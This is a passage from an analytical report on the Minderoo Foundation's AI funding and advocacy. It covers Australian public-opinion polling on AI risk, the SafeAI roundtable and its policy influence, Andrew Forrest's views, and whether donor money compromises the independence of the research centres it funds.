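That choice fits the concerns people raise unprompted. Talbot Mills surveyed 2,010 adults online between January 20 and 28, 2026, and asked them an open-ended question about the biggest risk of AI. SafeAI's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) reports that 22 per cent named job losses, 15 per cent misinformation and deepfakes, 15 per cent privacy, and 11 per cent crime. Loss of control came next at 10 per cent, down from 12 per cent in August. When shown a list of 17 concerns, 68 per cent said they were concerned about AI becoming conscious and surpassing human control, and only AI's effect on inequality scored lower. That item combines two fears, since an AI could escape control without being conscious.

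In SafeAI's January survey, 46 per cent of respondents said the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, 33 per cent said the opposite and 21 per cent were unsure. Writing for Minderoo in *Australians support AI innovation, but safety must come first*, Calabrese (2026) said that "most" Australians think the risks are greater. That was the most common answer but not a majority, and its share had not changed since August.

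The other figure is the 69 per cent who prefer strict rules to minimal ones. At first, 36 per cent of respondents chose strict rules that limit risk even if they slow innovation, 53 per cent chose a balanced approach and 5 per cent chose minimal rules. The pollsters then asked those who chose balance which way they leaned, "even if only slightly", and added their answers to the original groups. Almost half of the 69 per cent had therefore first chosen a balanced approach. The result still shows that few Australians want AI companies left alone. A better sign of changing opinion is the rise in the share who chose strict rules at the first question, from 28 to 36 per cent in about five months.

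On May 14, 2026, SafeAI held a roundtable at Parliament House in Canberra. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister and defence minister, attended with two other ministers responsible for technology. Nicholas Davis of the Human Technology Institute, which Minderoo funds, led the discussion. Minderoo Foundation's *8 things to know about artificial intelligence* lists three priorities that came out of it:

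- visible safeguards that build public trust
- sovereign capability, meaning Australian control over AI systems and infrastructure where it matters most
- a coordinated approach to AI policy across government

Minderoo Foundation's *Building trust in AI. Unlocking adoption* (2026) gives a fuller account and divides these into seven areas. Four concern public trust: a legal duty of care for digital platforms, privacy reform, more resources for Australia's AI Safety Institute, and clear rules on using creative work to train models. The other three are a strategy for data centres, a national capacity to test AI models, and Australian leadership on AI governance in the Indo-Pacific. The document does not mention extinction. Testing models before deployment is the proposal most relevant to both present harms and existential risk, because evaluators could look for discrimination and dangerous capabilities,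 but the document's examples are healthcare, finance, energy and critical infrastructure.

The roundtable also moved Minderoo somewhat away from the attitude of its university network. Powles and her colleagues had treated the power of technology companies as the problem. The Canberra account also calls for less dependence on foreign firms, but it presents safeguards as a way to speed up AI adoption and attract investment in data centres. A policy adviser from the data centre company CDC took part. This is compatible with reducing present harms, but a campaign to increase AI use has a different relationship with the industry from one that sets out to "tackle lawlessness".

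SafeAI's international work is closer to the concerns of the US-China dialogue. In July 2026 Forrest spoke about developing advanced AI safely at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. Minderoo and Tsinghua University also brought together officials, scientists and industry leaders from the United States, China and elsewhere to discuss cooperation on "shared frontier AI risks". Minderoo has not named the participants or specified the risks they discussed in its account of the meeting, so it is unclear whether these included loss of control. That month Minderoo also took part in the first UN Global Dialogue on AI in Geneva, where the agenda included child safety, scientific evidence and human accountability.

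AI then became one of Minderoo's five themes for the UN General Assembly in September 2026. A year earlier, none of the five outcomes in Minderoo Foundation's *Five ways UNGA80 moved global action forward* (2025) had concerned AI. The 2026 agenda included technology-facilitated abuse and control over personal data alongside human control of nuclear weapons. UN officials were also combining present harms with existential risk. That month the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, warned of a possible existential risk to humanity, while his office listed disruptions to services, communications and democratic systems, according to Farge's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*.

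### Andrew Forrest's views

Forrest talks about AI in more alarming terms than SafeAI does. In January 2025 he told the Brookings webinar that an AI arms race would be "way more dangerous than nuclear", according to its automated transcript. In Minderoo Foundation's *Genie in a bottle* he calls AI "the most brilliant, but dangerous, tool that has ever been created". When asked at the business summit in March 2026 whether AI woke him up at night, he replied, "No, it keeps me awake all night", according to AAP's *Fortescue founder losing sleep over AI nightmares*.

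His reasons are mostly about people using AI against each other. In March he cited the war on Iran and said AI makes a pre-emptive strike more tempting, because even a split-second advantage could count. He also worried that AI would replace social ties. AAP wrote that he was terrified of the technology going rogue, but the examples it quoted were about war, misunderstanding and loneliness. The agenda Minderoo published before the September 2026 General Assembly quotes him only on reforming the UN.

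Forrest is also an enthusiastic user of AI. Fortescue runs more than 200 self-driving trucks in the Pilbara, the mining region of Western Australia, and he credits AI with helping to balance the company's renewable power grid there. He also sees a humane use for AI in war, with the slogan "no harm to citizens". He told the webinar that AI could direct attacks at military targets and decision-makers and spare civilians, which would make leaders more reluctant to fight. This hope is in tension with the purpose of the dialogue he funds, because a country that believed AI was about to help an enemy kill its leaders would have a strong reason to strike first.

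### How far "present harms first" describes Minderoo

The phrase describes the university programs well and also fits most of SafeAI's work inside Australia, although the campaign's interest in data centres and investment fits neither framing. It does not describe the whole foundation, and never quite did, because the US-China dialogue predates the university network and has outlasted Minderoo's support for much of that network. Minderoo has generally worked on present harms in domestic policy and on catastrophic risks in diplomacy. Its published plans include both without ranking them.

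Two of Minderoo's staff at the Canberra roundtable had "Existential Threats" in their job titles. Tim Rutherford was head of that area and Michelle Park was a senior adviser. The titles are weak evidence of a change in priorities, because the phrase may refer to lethal heat and other dangers to human survival, which Minderoo also campaigns on.

Minderoo's grants also differ from those of a typical existential-risk funder. The foundation's own timeline of its AI work from 2019 to 2026 includes diplomacy, university research, guidance for company directors, privacy technology and law reform. It lists no grant for technical research on keeping advanced AI under human control, a large part of the field that Coefficient Giving supports.

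## Independence from the donor and influence on the field

Donor independence is a research centre's freedom to choose its questions and publish its findings regardless of what its funder prefers. Fiona David raised the equivalent concern about companies in 2020, when she gave industry capture as the reason for creating Minderoo's university network. In the launch announcement, which Social TV reprinted, she called industry capture "a massive problem" and said the field lacked support for experts and activists who had been "unflinching" about the industry.

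### Company money in AI research

David gave no figures, but *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, September 2020) gives some for the tobacco industry. It compares technology companies' funding of universities with what tobacco companies had done from the 1950s. The tobacco industry's research council boasted in 1986 of having spent more than US$130 million on independent research. Much of that research was good, but most of the money went to subjects other than the health effects of tobacco. The industry could influence science without falsifying anything, by funding research on other questions.

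Abdalla and Abdalla checked the websites and CVs of 267 tenure-track research professors in computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for funding from 14 large technology companies. Of the 149 whose funding they could determine, 77 (52 per cent) had received a grant or award from at least one of the companies. Among professors with at least one paper on AI ethics since 2015, the figure was 19 out of 33 (58 per cent). It rose to 32 out of 33 when they also counted graduate funding and past jobs, including internships. They also examined 17 commentaries on AI and society in *Nature* and *Science*, ten of which had at least one author with a financial tie to these companies.

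The figure of 32 out of 33 counts an old internship the same as a large recent grant, and it leaves out 16 ethics researchers whose ties were unknown. If none of those 16 had any ties, the share would still be 65 per cent. The ethics researchers were no more likely to have had direct company funding than professors working on AI in general, of whom 48 out of 83 had received it, so companies may have been funding AI research broadly rather than singling out their potential critics.

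Abdalla and Abdalla did not test whether funded professors reached less critical conclusions, and they do not claim that the companies meant to influence anyone. Their sample came from computer science departments at four elite universities, while Minderoo mostly chose lawyers, sociologists and scholars of the internet. The study supports David's worry about conflicts of interest but cannot show how much capture there was in the fields Minderoo later funded.

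*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that technology companies also control the data that researchers need to study them. Even if a foundation replaces a company's grant, it cannot give a university access to Facebook's records.

### The same argument applied to Minderoo

Google has used the capture argument against its own critics. It questioned research by the Campaign for Accountability because Oracle, which had a reason to hurt Google, was paying for it. Abdalla and Abdalla note the irony, since Google was accepting that a funder's interests can distort research. The same objection applies to Minderoo. A centre that hopes for another gift has a reason not to upset its donor, and the donor has interests in some of what the centre studies. Researchers may then avoid certain questions without anyone telling them to.

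From the start, Safiya Noble said she wanted UCLA's award to be "the first of many transformational investments", according to MyNewsLA's *UCLA receives $2.9 million for initiative on technology and power* (2020). MCTD at Cambridge has now relied on Minderoo for about six years. The 2026 gift is for the centre "to continue" its research, according to *Bringing responsible AI and business leadership together*, an announcement by CISL, the centre's new host institute. The gift is worth £1 million a year, a lot for a centre that had ten core staff in 2024.

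In June 2025 Minderoo Foundation held 245.7 million shares in the mining company Fortescue, worth A$3.7 billion, more than half of its A$7.0 billion endowment. Those shares supplied A$487.9 million of that year's A$661.4 million in investment income, or 74 per cent. This was down from 92 per cent the year before, because Fortescue's payments fell and income from other investments nearly tripled. The foundation is becoming less dependent on Fortescue, but bad news about the company would still hurt it financially far more than bad news about Google.

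This conflict is real but narrow, because most technology accountability research has nothing to do with iron ore. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy (MCTD) planned for its 2022 work to include mapping the environmental costs of making, running and maintaining autonomous systems, according to its *Annual report 2021-2022*. A study of how Fortescue's self-driving trucks affect mine workers or the landscape would fit the centre's interests in work and the environment, but it could embarrass the company that funds much of Minderoo's giving. MCTD's later subjects, such as police use of facial recognition in 2022 and generative AI's effect on novelists in 2025, carried no obvious risk of embarrassing Fortescue. This is consistent with the centre avoiding Fortescue, but also with it finding other subjects more important.

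Forrest's dispute with Meta creates the opposite risk, that a centre might be too quick to accept evidence against the company. He has sued Meta over scam advertisements, so research that makes social media platforms look careless suits him. SafeAI is more directly connected to the dispute. At its roundtable in Canberra in May 2026, participants discussed giving Australians a right to sue large platforms that breach a duty of care, according to Minderoo Foundation's *AI Roundtable Outcomes Report* (2026). Many scam victims would want that right too, and a new law would not necessarily help with lawsuits over old advertisements. Readers should still know that the campaign's founder is in a legal dispute with one of the companies the law would affect.

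Minderoo may have had most of its influence before any research began, when it chose whom to fund. David wanted to support people who were already "unflinching" critics, and a donor does not need to steer researchers who already agree with it. The tobacco industry similarly looked for receptive academics to fund, although Minderoo did so openly and had no product to defend. Choosing critics made the network less likely to produce a paper concluding that some fear about technology companies was exaggerated.

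Minderoo also had personal links to MCTD. In 2022 MCTD's nine-member advisory board included Sarah Wynn-Williams, the head of Minderoo's own technology program, and Julia Powles, the network's designer. Before Gina Neff became MCTD's director, she had led the report *AI @ Work*, which Minderoo released when the University of Oxford launched its small-grants fund. None of this is improper, and an advisory board does not usually run a centre, but Minderoo had a regular way to make its preferences known at Cambridge through the board.

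### How much the safeguards protect

Universities can reply that they, not their donors, appoint staff and decide what to publish. The head of Cambridge's humanities research centre announced Neff's appointment, although Andrew Forrest also supplied a statement, according to the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *Professor Gina Neff appointed to lead the Minderoo Centre*. In Perth, the UWA Tech & Policy Lab calls its Minderoo money "independent gift funding" and promises its researchers freedom from external influence. A gift usually gives the donor less control than a research contract, but it can still come with conditions. The funding agreements would be better evidence than these promises, because they would show whether Minderoo could approve a director, read drafts or stop paying early.

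Nothing in this account shows Minderoo changing a finding or blocking a paper. This is reassuring about direct interference, but much less so about subtler influence over which questions researchers study, because questions that go unasked leave no record. Tobacco companies' motives for funding research stayed hidden until lawsuits exposed them in 1998.

Income from other funders is a stronger protection for independence. By 2024 the Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy (MCTD) was working on projects with money from British research councils, the European Union and the International Committee of the Red Cross, according to its *Annual Report 2023-2024* (2024). It had hired one full-time researcher for the EU project and another for the Red Cross project, so those two posts did not depend on Minderoo's money. It is unclear what share of MCTD's budget Minderoo provided.

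UCLA's centre had other donors too. The Knight Foundation was already supporting it in 2019 (Roberts and Noble, *FPO Initiative*, 2019), and UCLA says it also received a gift from the Duke and Duchess of Sussex's Archewell Foundation. The best evidence that a centre can survive without Minderoo is the Western Australian lab, which the university made a Strategic Research Centre in November 2023, after Minderoo's gifts had stopped.

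Another reply is that no donor is free of interests. Governments pay for research on policies they want to defend, and other foundations have rich founders or large investments. Abdalla and Abdalla favour "sequestration", ending or sharply reducing financial ties between researchers and the industry they study, because disclosure only tells people that a conflict exists. Extending this rule to every interested donor would leave centres like MCTD with very little money. A mix of funders with different interests is more practical. None of them would be neutral, but a centre could continue its work after losing one.

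### Effects on research and law

MCTD's best-documented work on legislation concerned Britain's Online Safety Bill, which set out duties for internet platforms. In autumn 2021 Damian Collins, the MP who led the parliamentary committee examining the draft bill, asked the centre to help run a workshop on "safety by design", the idea that companies should build protections into a product from the start. Thirty-two people, including officials, company representatives and campaigners, attended the two-hour event in October.

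The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy (MCTD) then submitted written evidence. The centre says the committee's report included several of its recommendations, such as clearer definitions of harm, clarity about the regulator's powers and a role for marginalised groups in drafting codes of conduct. The invitation shows that the committee valued the centre's help. However, the recommendations are broad enough that other witnesses could have made them too, and a committee's report does not bind the government.

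The centre later organised a letter from 20 academics and campaigners asking the government to back amendments to the bill that would guarantee researchers access to platforms' data, which a donor's money cannot secure.

MCTD also helped the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British unions, with a draft law on AI at work. Neff co-chaired the advisory committee, which met three times by March 2024, and her staff organised its work, while lawyers hired by the unions wrote the text. This closely fit Minderoo's original aim to "empower workers". But the bill has no legal force unless Parliament passes it, so it is better evidence of the centre's standing with unions than of any change for employees.

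The centre's audience also grew. Its events drew more than 1,000 attendances in the year to March 2022 and more than 4,000 two years later. Website views rose from about 21,000 to 49,000. Those are respectable numbers for an academic centre, though they are a poor measure of whether anyone changed a decision.

### Later grants and careers

In May 2026, Humanity AI awarded one of its first grants to the Center on Resilience & Digital Justice for work on accountability and "repair" for harms from AI, according to the Ford Foundation. Noble directs this centre (UCLA DataX, *UCLA awarded $300,000 state grant to launch public interest technology pathways*). She earlier ran a Center on Race & Digital Justice while co-directing the Minderoo initiative (IPIE, *Safiya Noble*). The later centre is probably the earlier one renamed, since the names are so similar.

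Noble is therefore the link between Minderoo's money and Humanity AI's, but her present centre did not necessarily grow out of the Minderoo program. She already had backers before Minderoo. The MacArthur Foundation also made her a fellow in 2021 for her work on algorithmic discrimination, only about a year after the UCLA award. Minderoo's gift probably helped her do more of the work that others already supported.

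The same goes for Neff, who was already a professor at Oxford when she moved to MCTD. She went on to chair the strategy group of Responsible AI UK, a £31 million research consortium with government backing. In 2022 she also joined a call for an international panel on the information environment, modelled on the UN's climate science panel. The panel now exists as the IPIE and lists Noble among its experts. Meredith Whittaker was also well known before Minderoo funded her. Because Minderoo chose people who were already prominent, its contribution to their careers is hard to see. Its effect may have been larger for junior researchers, for whom a few years' salary can decide whether they stay in the field.

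### SafeAI and the Prime Minister's speech

Forrest had access to Australian regulators before SafeAI existed. In August 2024 he funded a private AI summit whose 32 participants discussed AI's "existential threat" and an "urgent need to provide support to regulators". Sinha and Panichi (2025) reported this in *Australian anti-tech retreat focused on 'existential threat' posed by AI*, using documents released under freedom-of-information laws. Australia's online-safety chief attended, but the other participants were unnamed. Supporting regulators can be useful when companies have far more staff and lawyers than they do. But it is uncomfortable for a man suing Meta to host the official who oversees online safety, especially if the public learns about it only through a document request. Minderoo handled the 2026 Canberra roundtable better because it published a list of attendees.

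Minderoo Foundation makes a larger claim about that roundtable in an account of its AI work, saying that many of the themes "were later reflected" in the Prime Minister's speech on AI. The roundtable did come first, on May 14, 2026, and Anthony Albanese gave the speech at the University of Sydney two months later, on July 15.

*AI in Australia's interests* (Albanese, 2026) includes all three of the roundtable's broad themes. Albanese spoke of building public trust, wanted more AI development in Australia so the country would depend less on foreign companies, and created an Office of AI in his own department to coordinate policy. The seven detailed priorities are a harder test of the roundtable's influence.

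| Roundtable priority | Government position before the roundtable | Albanese's speech |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care for platforms | Reform under way | One mention, as continuing work; no right to sue |
| Privacy reform | Reform under way | No mention |
| More resources for the AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million pledged in 2025 | No mention |
| Clear rules on creative work and AI training | Consultation under way in 2025 | No training on Australian work without the artist's control |
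| Data centre strategy | Expectations for large centres announced in March 2026 | Binding rules on location, power and water |
| National capacity to test AI models | A task for the new Safety Institute | No mention |
| Leadership in the Indo-Pacific | International engagement strategy | No specific plan for the region |

Only copyright and data centres received much attention in the speech, and the government was already working on both before Minderoo's roundtable. SBS's *Government announces long-awaited national plan for artificial intelligence* described the copyright consultation in 2025. Copyright was not on the roundtable's agenda, though participants raised it. The broad themes were not new either. The government released its National AI Plan on December 2, 2025, according to CBA Newsroom's *Australia's National AI plan released by federal government* (2025). Ayres, the industry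 minister, summarised its goals as capturing the opportunities of AI, spreading the benefits and keeping Australians safe. Ministers and officials attended the roundtable, so some of these ideas may have come from the government.

The Office of AI is the best case for Minderoo's influence. Participants at the roundtable had argued that AI policy could not sit in one portfolio, and Albanese conceded that the government's approach had until then been "issue-by-issue, sector by sector". Ayres and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, had both attended the roundtable, and they issued the government's announcement with him (Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, in *AI in Australia's interests*). The policy did change in those months. In *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), lawyers at Baker McKenzie called the speech a "significant shift". But Minderoo was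 one of several voices. Matulionyte's *Australia wants to 'manage' AI. What will that look like?* (2026) mentioned a group of leading economists who were active at the same time. The roundtable may have strengthened the case for coordination, but the dates and texts cannot show that the government would have acted differently without it.

On July 20 the government released the separate priorities on consumer safety that it had promised, and a month later Parliament appointed a joint committee on AI. Albanese wants to introduce his AI standards as legislation in early 2027. If Australians gain a right to sue platforms, or the AI Safety Institute gets a larger budget, Minderoo will have a better claim to influence over that change than over the speech, because its roundtable raised both ideas before the government had promised either.
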